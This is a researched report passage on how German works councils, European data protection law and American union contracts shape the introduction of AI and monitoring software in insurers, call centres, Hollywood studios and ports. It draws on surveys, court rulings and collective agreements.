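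Codetermination gives a works council a temporary veto over certain subjects. The council can stop an insurer from introducing an AI assistant on the insurer's own terms, but it can't keep the assistant out for good if the conciliation board approves a set of rules. A council that fears job losses has no right to block the system for that reason, but it can block it over the logs the system keeps of employees' activity. It may use this leverage to win promises on retraining or job security that it could not otherwise demand.

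Large-scale job cuts fall under different rules. In a company with more than 20 employees, management must negotiate with the council over whether and how to carry out a major reorganisation. The council can't force an agreement on the reorganisation itself, but it can insist on a social plan that compensates the employees it harms.

Negotiations over a system like the assistant usually end in a works agreement, a written contract that binds the employer and applies directly to employees. At the insurer, the agreement might require the company to delete logs after 30 days, show managers only totals for whole departments, and keep the data out of appraisals and dismissals. It might also require automatic minutes to stay off unless everyone in the meeting consents.

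Companies can draw on published templates and guides when writing such agreements. vbw's *Muster Betriebsvereinbarung zur Nutzung von KI* (2026), a template from a Bavarian business association, uses the European Union's definition of AI and covers all employees except senior executives. Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung* (2026), a guide from the digital industry's association, discusses when a separate AI agreement is the right choice. A company may already have a general software agreement that covers most of the council's concerns.

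### The Hamburg ruling on ChatGPT

An employer can avoid much of this process by letting employees use their own accounts instead of providing an AI assistant. A global manufacturer of medical technology allowed its employees to use ChatGPT and similar tools for work and published guidelines on its intranet. Employees who chose to use the tools did so in a web browser, through private accounts they paid for themselves, and had to label anything they produced with AI. The group works council, which represents employees across the group of companies, asked the Hamburg labour court for an injunction against the use of these tools. The court refused on 16 January 2024. Littler, a law firm involved in the case, describes this as the first decision on the issue.

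The council argued that the guidelines regulated employees' conduct, which would have required its agreement. The court replied that they only regulated how people did their work, over which the council has no codetermination right. It also rejected the argument about monitoring. SHRM, an American association of HR professionals, reports that ChatGPT was not installed on the company's equipment and that the accounts belonged to the employees. Managers therefore could not look up what employees had typed, though OpenAI might know. According to the blog Employment Law Worldview, the court found no codetermination right over health and safety either.

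The result would probably be different for the insurer in Cologne, which provides company accounts and can read the logs. SKW Schwarz, another law firm, also stresses that the decision depended on how the company made the tools available. The ruling therefore does not change the main rule and binds no other court. In July 2026, Covington still advised employers to treat rules on how staff use AI as a high-risk subject for codetermination.

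Two federal court decisions, neither involving AI, suggest that codetermination depends on whether the employer can observe employees through a system, wherever it runs and whether or not it stores anything. Hugo Sinzheimer Institut's *BR-Rechte beim Personalmanagement mit KI* (2025), a presentation from a labour law institute close to the unions, compares the Hamburg ruling with a 2023 Federal Administrative Court decision on a public employer's Facebook page. Facebook also runs on someone else's computers, but the employer could read what visitors wrote about named staff, and the court held that such a page can count as monitoring technology. In July 2024, the Federal Labour Court held that headsets that let a retailer's managers listen to conversations between shop staff required codetermination, even though nobody recorded the conversations.

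Private accounts solve the employer's legal problem, but the company can't control what happens to customer data that employees paste into them. Employees also pay for a tool that benefits their employer, and their prompts are hidden from their manager but not from the AI provider. A council that agreed rules for a company account might protect them better. ZEW researchers found that German employees mostly use AI applications that their employer did not introduce, so this kind of use seems to be widespread, and the council's strongest right doesn't cover much of the AI that people use at work.

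### How often companies involve their councils

Many works councils report that employers don't do what the law requires. For *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace*, Krzywdzinski and Wotschack (2026) surveyed managers by telephone at 385 German companies in 2024 and 440 in 2025 on behalf of the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin. They also interviewed council members, usually the chair, at 224 of these companies in the first year and 233 in the second. All the companies had at least 50 employees, and about half had more than 250. They came from manufacturing, energy and service industries in which AI has many uses.

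In 2025, 53 percent of works councils took part in introducing new technology, 44 percent in monitoring its use and only 35 percent in planning it. These figures were not significantly different from those for 2024. The low involvement in planning matters most, because the company chooses the product and decides what it will record during planning. By the time the council sees a finished system, changing it may mean breaking a contract with the vendor.

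Krzywdzinski and Wotschack describe two worlds of codetermination. In about half of the companies surveyed, management regularly involves the works council. In the other half, the council has to fight to use its legal rights, and the two sides argue about how long a pilot project may last, whether the council can call in an expert, and what happens to the data. Both kinds of company exist in every industry surveyed, though cooperation is somewhat more common in larger companies. National law can't explain the difference, because all the councils have the same rights.

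Councils learned a lot about AI between the two surveys.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with at least one AI application in regular use | 50% | 62% |
| Council members who got enough information from management | 25% | 37% |
| Council members with enough opportunities for training on AI | 42% | 57% |
| Councils that had done nothing to build up expertise on AI | 70% | 51% |
| Councils that had used their right to a paid expert | 16% | 17% |
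| Council members who reported disputes over what counts as AI | 22% | 28% |
| Companies with a works agreement specifically on AI | 4 | 31 |

The last row is a count of companies from the council interviews. As a share, it rose from about 2 percent to 13 percent. The two samples only partly overlap, which could distort the comparison. But among the 160 companies that took part in both years, the number with an AI agreement rose from 2 to 12, and the number with an agreement on IT systems in general rose from 17 to 23. The increase seems to be real, although most companies that use AI still have no agreement specifically about it.

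If a scheduling program counts as AI, the works council can call in an expert at the company's expense without showing that it needs one, whereas management can contest the need if the program is ordinary software. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack suggest that this is one reason why disputes over the definition of AI have become more common. Few councils have used the right to an expert so far, and they found it harder to get outside advice in 2025 than in 2024.

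Companies are also starting to use AI in personnel management, where the law gives councils the most power. A quarter of companies used or piloted AI there in 2025. About 15 percent had a chatbot that answered employees' questions, and 11 percent used AI for the first screening of job applicants. A company may need the works council's agreement to use the chatbot because of what it records. For the screening tool, it may also need the council's consent to the selection criteria.

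### What companies did with the time they saved

Managers were more convinced of AI's benefits than council members. Over the two surveys, 76 percent of managers and 62 percent of council members thought that it raised productivity. In 2025, Krzywdzinski and Wotschack asked managers at companies that used AI and saw such gains what they had done with them. Managers could give more than one answer:

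| Use of the productivity gain | Share of these companies |
|---|---|
| Better products and fewer errors | 82% |
| Less overtime | 70% |
| More demanding jobs | 68% |
| Less intense work | 47% |
| Fewer staff | 40% |

Krzywdzinski and Wotschack emphasise that only a minority of the companies that saw gains cut staff. Still, that minority was 40 percent, which is a lot for a technology that most of these companies had only recently introduced. If about three-quarters of all companies saw gains, then around 30 percent of all companies cut staff, which is close to the one-third of managers who reported a slight fall in jobs because of AI. No managers reported massive job losses.

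The other answers show workers gaining in ways that wage statistics miss. Less overtime means more free time, but also less money for anyone who relied on overtime pay. A more demanding job may lead to a higher pay grade or just be harder. The survey didn't measure how large any of these changes were, so a company that cancelled a few late shifts counts the same as one that ended all overtime. Managers also have a reason to mention better products more readily than job cuts, and nobody checked their answers against payroll records.

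Every company in the survey had a works council, so the survey can't show what effect councils have. To find out whether councils lead companies to cut overtime rather than staff, researchers would need to ask similar companies without councils the same questions. Those companies may also cut overtime rather than staff, because skilled workers are hard to replace or because AI doesn't yet do enough to make anyone redundant.

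In the survey, where the works council took part in introducing technology, employees were more likely to take part as well, and they accepted AI more readily. This fits the view that people trust a system more when their representatives have examined it. But managers who involve the council may also be better at explaining new technology to their staff, or may choose systems that threaten staff less. Between the two survey years, the share of managers who described acceptance of AI as high grew from 15 to 25 percent, and the share of council members who did so grew from 28 to 40 percent. Council involvement stayed about the same over that period, so growing private use of chatbots is a more likely reason for the increase.

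### Three technology companies and Deutsche Telekom

Case studies can show how some councils gain influence that others with the same rights lack. *Building Worker Voice and Power in AI Decisions*, published in the journal *Work and Occupations* in January 2026, examines efforts by councils at three German information and communications technology companies to influence how their employers chose and used AI tools. Its aim is to identify the conditions under which workers can gain a real say in such decisions. Because the companies are in the same country and industry, they share the same law and much of the same technology, so neither can explain much of the difference between them.

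Comparative research by Doellgast, who studies employment relations at Cornell University, and her co-authors finds that talks between unions, councils and employers influence AI more effectively where employers can't easily escape them, where institutions support collective worker voice, and where worker representatives include more vulnerable groups. The first condition matters because a company that can cheaply and legally send work to a subcontractor without a council may respond to an agreement on monitoring by moving the monitored jobs there. The third matters for the same reason, since a council that protects only core staff makes it more attractive to shift work to people the agreement doesn't cover.

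Deutsche Telekom, the former state telephone company, shows what an effective council can do. Since 2016 its group works council and management have reached several agreements on digital technology, including some specifically on AI. They drew up a roadmap for digital projects and an "AI Manifesto" to guide decisions about new systems. They also developed a type of IT agreement that is easier to adapt as the technology changes. A roadmap lets the council see projects coming before management has chosen a product, which helps with the weakness that the Weizenbaum survey found in the planning stage.

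*Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace*, published by the American think tank Equitable Growth, attributes the Telekom council's position to strong data protection and collective bargaining rights. An employer that needs the council's agreement to process employees' data has a reason to discuss other matters with it too. These rights exist throughout Germany, but about half of the councils in the Weizenbaum survey report little involvement, so Telekom is a better example of what German law makes possible than of what is typical. Resources probably explain part of the difference. A large company's council has full-time members who can specialise in IT, whereas in a company with 80 employees the members do council work alongside their ordinary jobs.

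### Does negotiation slow companies down?

Employers object that negotiating over AI takes too long. The Confederation of German Employers' Associations (BDA) demanded a reform of the Works Constitution Act in September 2026, as Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Arbeitgeber* reports. It wants deadlines for negotiations and a right for employers to act alone in urgent cases until a conciliation board decides. Its president, Rainer Dulger, argued that delays to digitalisation ultimately lead to job losses.

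The courts define monitoring technology broadly, which gives this complaint some force. Ius Laboris estimates that 80 percent of IT applications reveal something about users' behaviour or performance. The law firm Luther argues that the definition now covers, in effect, all software, and that some councils use the rule to obstruct change in general. AI makes the problem worse because vendors update their products often. If an update enables an office assistant to take meeting minutes automatically, managers gain a new way to observe staff, so the company may have to return to the council about a tool it already uses.

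If the assistant saved each of the insurer's 600 employees half an hour a week, and an hour of their work cost €40, each week of negotiation would cost the company €12,000. Three months of talks would cost about €156,000. That could still be less than the cost of introducing an unsuitable system or having a court suspend a suitable one. The calculation assumes that employees would use the assistant from the first day and that the company would put the saved time to good use.

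The evidence that such delays are common comes mainly from employers and their lawyers. *German Government Reform Package* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, says that codetermination over IT often creates a lot of administrative work and can delay digital projects. Clients usually call a lawyer when negotiations are going badly, so the firm's experience may not be representative. The analysis also doesn't separate the time the law requires from the time companies lose by involving the council late.

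Statistical studies of works councils and technology adoption have had mixed results. Genz and colleagues found less digital equipment in plants with councils, while Findeisen and colleagues found no clear sign that councils reduced the number of robots. All the companies in the Weizenbaum survey had councils, and the share with AI in regular use rose by 12 percentage points in a year. Managers named data protection and data quality as their biggest difficulties. Some companies gave up on AI after a pilot project, most often in IT (40 companies). Krzywdzinski and Wotschack explain that expectations had often been too high. Councils don't prevent adoption, but companies without them, which the survey didn't cover, might have moved faster.

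Unions reject the employers' proposals. IG Metall, the metalworkers' union, opposed any cut in councils' rights, as dpa-AFX's *IG Metall* (2026) reports. The Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, the unions' research foundation, says in its press release *Mitbestimmte Unternehmen sind bei Digitalisierung erfolgreicher* that companies with codetermination are more successful at digitalisation. Such companies also tend to be larger, which itself helps with digitalisation.

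The government has taken a middle position. In July the coalition promised to make it simpler and faster for companies to introduce software and updates, while respecting councils' rights (Bundesregierung, *Ein Programm für Aufschwung und Beschäftigung*, 2026). It asked employers and unions to develop suggestions together rather than proposing a rule itself. Hall and Soskice would expect a coordinated economy to write regulations this way. *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026) reports that in early December the two sides agreed on a joint position about the opportunities of AI but not about codetermination. This method works only when both sides prefer some deal to the existing law. The unions already have the rights they want and lose nothing if the talks fail, unless the government then decides without them.

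As a compromise, a company and its council could agree once on what managers may see, then approve updates automatically unless they add a new way to observe employees. Telekom's flexible agreements resemble this approach. Deadlines for the conciliation board would also shorten disputes without removing the council's veto. Letting employers introduce systems before reaching an agreement would be a bigger change, because the council would then have to negotiate about a system that people already depend on.

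### Workplaces without a council

Most German employees don't have the disputed rights in practice. Only 7 percent of workplaces have a works council, but because councils are concentrated in large companies, they represent one in three private-sector employees, down from one in two in 1996. These figures come from the German Economic Institute, which is close to employers, and appear in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung article.

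Even a works council doesn't guarantee employees a say in new technology. If the Weizenbaum figures held for everyone in the private sector who has a council, only about one in six private-sector employees would work at a company where the council takes part in introducing new technology (⅓ × 0.53), and about one in nine where it takes part in planning (⅓ × 0.35). The estimates are rough because the survey left out small companies and several industries. They fit Thelen's division between protected and unprotected workers. A clerk at a small German accounting firm without a council has little more collective influence over AI than a clerk in Chicago, although German and European data protection law still limits what her employer may record.

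The decline of works councils makes it harder to credit or blame them for how AI affects Germany as a whole. Councils can't directly slow AI adoption or benefit workers in the 93 percent of workplaces that don't have one.

The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption* describes a project that runs from November 2025 to September 2028 and combines official company records with new surveys of employers. The researchers want to know whether works councils affect companies' decisions to adopt AI, the kinds they choose and how they use them. A council might leave the number of AI systems unchanged but lead a company to choose one that helps claims handlers instead of one that replaces them.

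Unlike the Weizenbaum survey, the project could compare companies with and without councils. It will still face the problem Genz and colleagues raised, that employees may elect a council because they expect new technology to threaten their jobs. Following the same companies before and after they adopt AI would help, as it did in the research on robots, and so would finding companies that gained or lost a council for reasons unrelated to technology.

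## AI in call centres in Germany, Norway, the United States and Canada

Deutsche Telekom's works council negotiates over software that call centres in many other countries also use. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a foundation close to the German Social Democrats, finds that AI tools for managing staff are spreading quickly through European contact centres, largely because suppliers build them into business software that companies already have. Agents in Bonn, Oslo and Dallas may therefore work with similar software. If their employers use it differently, the law, the union or the manager is more likely to explain the difference than the technology.

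### What the tools do to an agent's work

Supervisors can listen to only a few calls a week, but speech analysis software can check every call for the agent's tone of voice, speaking pace and use of the script. The same analysis can run during the call, with on-screen prompts to slow down or sound more sympathetic. Automated scheduling sets agents' shifts and breaks and measures how closely they keep to them. In *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace* (Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe, 2026), an agent at the British telecommunications company BT says his score fell whenever a call ran into his break.

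Sean O'Brady, who studies call centres at McMaster University in Canada, says that chatbots answer the simple questions, so agents spend most of their day on complicated ones from customers who are already angry (interview in Isaacs, 2026, *Angry callers, complex calls*).

This also makes old targets unfair. Suppose 60 of every 100 calls are simple and take 3 minutes each, while 40 are hard and take 10. The average call lasts 5.8 minutes. If a chatbot handles 50 of the simple calls, the remaining 50 calls average 8.6 minutes. An agent with a 6-minute target would then miss it while working at the same speed as before.

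### A German agreement and a Norwegian complaint

*Negotiating limits on algorithmic management in digitalised services* (Doellgast, Wagner and O'Brady, 2023) compares call centres at two similar telecommunications companies, one in Germany and one in Norway. Both companies used software to monitor agents remotely and manage their work. Employee representatives at both won limits that protected agents' privacy and discretion, but they relied on different sources of power in each country.

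The German works council used its codetermination rights over monitoring technology. Greco (2023) reports in *Research offers insight into AI protections for workers* that management agreed to consult the council before buying new systems and to disclose its digital technology plans for the next two years. These terms resemble Deutsche Telekom's, which Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues (2025) describe in *Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management*, a collection for the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations' labour agency.

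At Telekom, managers may see performance figures only for groups of at least five employees. Agents can look up their own figures, but team leaders may not ask for them. The agreements also prohibit using speech analysis to monitor emotions and regulate when and for how long team leaders may listen to calls.

Suppose five agents in a team take the same number of calls. Four average 6 minutes a call and the fifth averages 11. Their manager sees only the team's average of 7 minutes. She can offer the whole team training, but she can't discipline the slowest agent because she can't tell who it is. For the same reason, she can't help that agent individually unless the agent comes forward.

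In Norway, managers recorded agents' computer screens and introduced AI software that increased surveillance. When talks failed, the union complained to the Norwegian Data Protection Authority, which ruled that the video monitoring was illegal. Management and the union then returned to their usual cooperation. Management consulted the union about a training platform that identifies gaps in agents' skills, and gave the union a place on a task force that limited how speech analysis could be used to track individual performance.

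Talks failed before the ruling and succeeded afterwards, which is good evidence that the ruling gave the Norwegian union leverage. But two companies can't show how call centres in Norway and Germany differ on average. The comparison shows two ways to win similar limits, but because both countries are coordinated economies, it doesn't show whether workers could have won them in a liberal economy. *Algorithmic Management*, an article published by the Weizenbaum Institute, cites case studies that found works councils also influenced such software in manufacturing and retail, so the German result is not an isolated one.

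### Data protection law without a union

European data protection law gives workers rights that don't depend on a works council. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies in the European Union and Norway, employers must have a specific purpose for collecting personal data, collect no more than that purpose requires, and be open about how they use it (Molina, Butollo and colleagues, *It takes two to code*, 2023). For example, an employer that records every agent's screen all day to find out who needs training would have to explain why a few recordings were not enough. The GDPR also lets countries add more specific rules for employment through laws or collective agreements.

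A complaint usually comes only after agents have worked under a system, whereas codetermination can begin before it is introduced. In Greco's article, Doellgast describes the Norwegian route as less efficient but notes that Norwegian law covers all workers, while many Germans have no collective agreement or only a weak works council. The GDPR also protects those Germans, so in principle they could complain as the Norwegian union did, but Molina and colleagues report that enforcement is uneven, both between countries and in small firms, low-wage industries and workplaces with few union members.

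Interviews with British and Greek agents suggest that data protection law does little by itself to limit routine monitoring. In 2022 and early 2023, Dencik and colleagues spoke to 22 people in Britain who worked for BT or the outsourcing company Teleperformance, and 12 at Teleperformance in Greece. The GDPR applies in Greece, and Britain has a nearly identical law. Agents in Greece said that managers monitored everything from toilet breaks to tone of voice, and one BT agent counted 16 performance targets. Many of the BT agents belonged to the Communication Workers Union, so having a union didn't prevent close monitoring either. Some of this monitoring may have been legal, since the GDPR restricts the collection of performance data but doesn't ban it.

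The agents blamed managers and the business model more than the technology. One supervisor may ignore a break that runs two minutes over, while another may use it to push someone out. A BT employee recalled an older colleague who listened to customers before he started on the work, took too long according to the statistics, and eventually had to leave. Some differences between call centres therefore come from individual managers rather than national institutions. Dencik and colleagues found many of their interviewees through unions and personal contacts, so their sample may include too many dissatisfied agents.

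### Union contracts in North American call centres

American call centres employ nearly four million people and are largely non-union, according to Jacobin's *The Fight to Unionize US Call Center Workers* (2024). The Communications Workers of America (CWA) represents agents at several large telecommunications companies and airlines. In a 2023 statement to US senators, its secretary-treasurer says that CWA contracts require managers to announce monitoring sessions in advance, hold fewer of them, and use the results for coaching instead of discipline (Salaam, in *Written Comments for AI Insight Forum on Workforce*). The contracts also guarantee agents time between calls, and newer agreements on working from home limit the use of webcams.

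Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues report that CWA contracts at some companies also restrict discipline for missing time targets. Such a rule would protect agents whose average call became longer because a chatbot took the simple calls.

Telekom's agreements keep individual figures from managers, whereas these American contracts let managers see the figures but restrict how they use them. Limits on use are harder to enforce when AI transcribes every call. Union contracts generally require just cause for dismissal, but O'Brady told Isaacs that an employer who wants to get rid of someone can now search the transcripts for errors, which even the best agents make. Arbitrators see a list of genuine mistakes and often don't recognise that the employer singled that person out. One union agreement addresses this by forbidding managers to track calls with keyword searches.

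Surveys of CWA members suggest that the contracts solve only part of the problem. In *Making call center jobs better*, a report for the union, Doellgast and O'Brady (2020) analysed an online survey of about 2,100 agents that began in December 2017, before generative AI. About 70 percent said their employers used monitoring data mainly for discipline, 77 percent reported high or very high stress, and 24 percent constantly took medication for stress or anxiety. Only about 5 percent of the agents the union represented at the main employers responded, and those under stress may have been more likely to do so.

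Stress varied widely between companies with the same union. About a third of agents reported very high stress at the two companies with the lowest levels, compared with over 60 percent at most of the others. The company with the least stress gave agents more training and relied less on discipline, and its agents feared outsourcing less. *Collective Voice and Worker Well-being* (O'Brady and Doellgast, 2021) combined survey answers from 1,894 people with interviews and focus groups. It found that effective bargaining and activism by union officials can reduce emotional exhaustion by making monitoring fairer and more useful for developing agents' skills.

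In a later survey of nearly 3,000 CWA members, most said automated feedback increased their stress. Some prompts recommended solutions that broke company policy, so agents risked discipline for following them. But tools that helped agents find information or learn new skills improved job satisfaction, according to Salaam. Agents seem to object more to tools that judge or direct them than to AI in general.

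All of these surveys covered agents whom a union represented, so they can't show how stress or monitoring differs in non-union call centres. The evidence from those is thinner:

- Doellgast says in an article on Portside that American workers have some rights to information about AI where there is a union and none where there isn't.
- Maximus, a government contractor, used AI that let managers follow several calls at once and notice long silences or changes in mood. Its non-union staff went on strike several times in 2022 and 2023 over stress, tight control and short breaks, as Salaam reports.
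- CWA accuses Concentrix, an outsourcing company, of punishing two workers who spoke out about AI.

Monitoring is also common outside call centres. *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (Equitable Growth, 2026) describes a 2024 survey in which 69 percent of American workers reported some form of electronic monitoring and 37 percent said it measured their productivity.

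Working from home has given employers in both the United States and Canada new leverage. Doellgast, O'Brady and Kim (2026) found that local unions resisted this with uneven success. Canadians have no legal right to work from home, and O'Brady says agents file fewer grievances because they fear losing the arrangement. Agents who work from home also see less of their colleagues and union representatives.

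### Similar tools in other workplaces

The ILO collection includes two cases about software that tracks or directs people as they move around a workplace. In one, Boliden, a Swedish mining company, locates its workers by wifi. Under a local agreement, each worker has an anonymous number, and the company can identify someone only in an emergency, when a union representative enters a password.

In Las Vegas, a hotel employer introduced an app that set the order in which housekeepers cleaned their rooms. The Culinary Union, which has over 60,000 members, had won the right to bargain over new technology in 2018, when its members were ready to strike over it. The union demanded the app's data, and a member's son wrote a program that found hundreds of cases of housekeepers cleaning more rooms than the contract allowed. The housekeepers regained control over their routes, and the union's 2023 contracts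 added privacy rights against tracking.

The American union won a result similar to the Swedish one, but it first had to win the right to negotiate. Swedish law already requires employers to negotiate over significant changes to people's work.

Neither the German nor the CWA agreements would necessarily protect contractors' agents like those in a South Korean case. In December 2023, KB Bank announced that it would drop two call centre contractors, and 240 agents would have lost their jobs. Their union blamed chatbots, which had reduced customer contacts by 30 percent. After the union protested outside the bank and gained support from the public, politicians and the union of the bank's permanent staff, the bank kept both contractors. At Deutsche Telekom, by contrast, under a 2010 agreement the company should first use automation to reduce subcontracting. This favours Telekom's own staff over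 agents at its subcontractors, the kind of divide that Thelen describes.

Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues found their cases through conferences and recommendations and spoke mostly to worker representatives. Their cases can therefore show what unions can win but not how often, and probably include too few failures.

### A CWA member and a German agent without a council

No study directly compares American union members with unorganised German agents, but the agreements and laws allow a rough comparison, with Deutsche Telekom as the standard.

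| | Deutsche Telekom | CWA contracts | German call centre without a council or collective agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can managers see individual performance figures? | No, only for groups of five or more | Yes | Yes, within data protection law |
| Can they use the figures for discipline? | No | Contracts restrict it | Yes, within data protection and dismissal law |
| Can the software analyse emotions? | No | Yes, unless the contract forbids it | No, under the EU's AI Act |
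| Do representatives have a say over new tools? | Yes, with codetermination rights | Some, depending on the contract | No |
| What happens if AI replaces the job? | Retraining for another post | Often a right to another post | Legal protection against dismissal, except in very small firms |

The CWA member comes closer than the German agent to the Telekom standard in her influence over how managers use the tools, because she has a representative who can read the contract, demand information and challenge a punishment. The German agent has stronger legal rights over her data, but she would have to enforce them alone, and the Greek interviews suggest that few people in her position manage to.

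The German system has the advantage of giving far more workers representation. A third of German private-sector employees have a works council. In the United States, the eight main employers in the 2017 survey had about 37,600 agents under CWA contracts, or about 1 percent of American call centre staff. Unorganised German agents can elect a council without their employer's consent, while Americans must usually win a union election and then negotiate a contract. Helpline staff at the National Eating Disorders Association won their election in 2023, but four days after the result became official, the association replaced them with a chatbot. It soon had to shut the chatbot down for giving inappropriate answers.

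## Union contracts on AI in Hollywood and at American ports

American workers have no works councils, so they gain a formal say over AI mainly by forming a union, bargaining with their employer and, if talks fail, going on strike. In 2025, only 10.0 percent of employees belonged to a union, half the share in 1983, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members — 2025* (2026). *Union Membership Stagnated in 2025*, a summary by the think tank CEPR, reports that collective bargaining covered 11.2 percent of employees overall and 6.8 percent in the private sector, or about 8.4 million people. Coverage in Denmark is 81 percent.

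Yet some American unions have won more than German law would give them. The contract for dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts bans fully automated terminals until 2030, a ban that no German works council could insist on.

### What an employer has to negotiate

Under the National Labor Relations Act, an employer whose staff have a union must bargain in good faith over pay, hours and other conditions of employment, but it doesn't have to reach an agreement. If talks reach a genuine deadlock, the employer can usually go ahead with its last offer, whereas a German employer must wait for the conciliation board.

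Whether the decision to introduce AI counts as a condition of employment depends largely on the employer's motive. In *Fibreboard* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer had to bargain before replacing its maintenance staff with a contractor, because the work stayed the same and the company wanted to save on labour. In *First National Maintenance* (1981), the Court held that a company did not have to bargain over its decision to close part of its business, because that decision concerned the direction of the firm.

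An insurer that replaces claims clerks with an AI system to save wages looks like the first company, while one that uses AI to create a new kind of insurance looks more like the second. Many projects do both. By early 2026, the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, had not ruled on layoffs caused by AI. Some unions had withdrawn cases because they feared President Trump's appointees would set a bad precedent.

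Employers must nearly always bargain over the effects of a decision, such as severance pay. But the employer has already made the decision by then, so the union has little left to trade. Unions therefore try to write rules on technology into their contracts in advance.

### Why a non-union firm can't simply set up a works council

Section 8(a)(2) of the same Act forbids employers to dominate or interfere with a labour organisation. Congress passed the ban in the 1930s to stop companies from creating unions they controlled. The Board also applies it to committees that management sets up, that include employees, and that deal with management over pay, hours or working conditions, as OnLabor's *WSJ Columnist Jenkins Gets the Law Wrong on VW Works Council* explains. In the leading case, *Electromation v. NLRB* (1994), the Seventh Circuit upheld the Board's finding that "action committees" of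 employees and managers at a non-union company were unlawful.

A German-style council discusses working conditions with management all the time, so an American firm that created one without a union would risk breaking US labor law. Volkswagen held back from creating one at its factory in Chattanooga, Tennessee, for this reason. Sachs, in *A New Way Forward for VW Tennessee*, sees a possible way round the ban. In *Crown Cork & Seal* (2001), the National Labor Relations Board allowed a factory committee to recommend changes to hours, layoff procedures and other conditions. It reasoned that the committee was exercising power delegated by management, so it was part of management and couldn't be "dealing with" it.

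A council set up on this basis could discuss an AI system, but the plant manager would still make the final decision. The council would lack the independence and the temporary veto that give German councils their influence.

### The writers' contract of 2023

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) represents film and television writers. It bargains with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which negotiates for the major studios. In 2023 the writers went on strike for nearly five months, and 99 percent of those voting approved the resulting contract, according to the Kentucky public broadcaster LPM (2023).

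The guild had made three demands about AI, according to the law firm McGuireWoods: that AI not write or rewrite scripts, that studios not use its output as source material, and that nobody train AI on members' work. The guild largely won the second, won part of the first and postponed the third.

Under Article 72 of the contract, printed in the WGA's *2023 MBA MOA* (2023), AI can't be a "writer" because it is not a person, and text it produces is not "literary material", the contract's term for writers' work. Studios may give AI text to a writer, but they must disclose where it came from. The text doesn't count as source material when the guild decides on credits, and it can't disqualify the writer from the further rights that the author of an original work may keep.

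The clause on pay matters most, because a rewrite costs less than a new script. Without it, at hypothetical minimum fees of $100,000 for a screenplay and $40,000 for a rewrite, a studio could save $60,000 by generating a draft with a chatbot and hiring a writer to "rewrite" it. Article 72 makes the studio pay the writer at least the full $100,000, plus a supplement that writers receive when they start without assigned material. If a second writer later revises the script, he gets the rewrite fee, because he is working from a person's text.

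In the contract, the companies also promise not to publish AI text to evade the rules. Without this promise, a studio could publish an AI-written story and then treat it as an existing work for a writer to adapt.

Writers may use AI if the company consents, and the result counts as their own work. A company can't require a writer to use a program such as ChatGPT to produce scripts, though it can require one that checks for plagiarism. It can also refuse to let writers use AI, for example because this might weaken the copyright in a film. The studios therefore had their own reason to keep human writers.

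Article 72 prevents studios from saving money by paying writers less for AI drafts, but it doesn't require them to hire a given number of writers. If AI lets one writer do the work of two, a studio can still avoid paying the second. Each side reserved its legal rights on AI training, leaving the question to courts or later negotiations.

### What changed for writers and actors in 2026

The writers' next contract, which runs from May 2026 to May 2030, keeps all of these rules and adds one about training. Under the new rule, as summarised by the WGA (2026), a studio that licenses writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system must notify the guild in writing. The guild can ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers, but the studio doesn't have to pay them anything.

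| What the guild demanded in 2023 | Contract of 2023 | Contract of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI may not write or rewrite scripts | Studios may use AI text, but it lowers neither the writer's fee nor her credit | No change |
| AI text may not be source material | Agreed for writing credits | No change |
| Nobody may train AI on writers' work | Both sides reserve their rights | Studios must report licences and discuss them on request |

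Actors won more new rules. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, distinguishes digital replicas, which imitate a particular performer, from synthetics, which look human but don't depict anyone in particular. Under the 2023 contract, studios could use a replica to dub a performance into another language without asking the actor. They will need consent for productions that start filming from July 2027, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). Studios must pay an actor who supplies an existing replica of herself at least the daily minimum rate for its use. They must also report licences for AI training on much the same terms as for writers.

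Another new clause bars studios from using an actor's replica during a strike if the use would require the actor's consent and the actor could refuse to work because of the strike. Without this clause, a studio could keep filming with replicas of striking actors.

Synthetic performers were harder to settle. The union had been expected to propose that a production using one pay what an actor would have earned into a compensation fund. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that the studios rejected this "Tilly Tax", named after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood, because they considered such performers still hypothetical. Instead, they stated that they do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value", even compared with a digital replica of a real actor, whom the studio would have to pay. The contract doesn't define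 the phrase, so an arbitrator may have to.

The union can also seek damages above the fee that an actor would have received. Suppose an actor costs $50,000, a synthetic performer costs $5,000, and a producer who breaks the rules has an even chance of losing the arbitration. If damages were limited to the actor's fee, breaking the rules would have an expected cost of $30,000 (5,000 + ½ × 50,000), which is less than the cost of hiring the actor. With damages of $100,000, the expected cost would be $55,000, and hiring the actor would be cheaper. The union also expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, which could disrupt a filming schedule.

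There is little public evidence on how well the Hollywood rules work. The 2023 contract lets the guild request meetings about AI with each company at least twice a year. Written By, the guild's magazine, reports that the guild has met with every major studio and urged them to "come off the sidelines" over AI developers' use of writers' work. The meetings aren't evidence that writers learn when a draft came from AI. An executive could paste a chatbot's text into a document without saying so, and the writer might have no way to find out. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, took a different route in May 2025, when it filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board accusing Llama Productions, a video game company, of replacing performers' work with AI without bargaining first.

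### The dockworkers' contract

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) bargains with the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), which represents shipping lines and terminal operators from Maine to Texas. ILA members stopped work for three days in October 2024, their first strike along the whole coast since 1977. They went back after winning a pay rise, but automation remained unsettled until January 2025. FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports* reports that the contract covers 24,000 workers and passed with nearly 99 percent of the vote.

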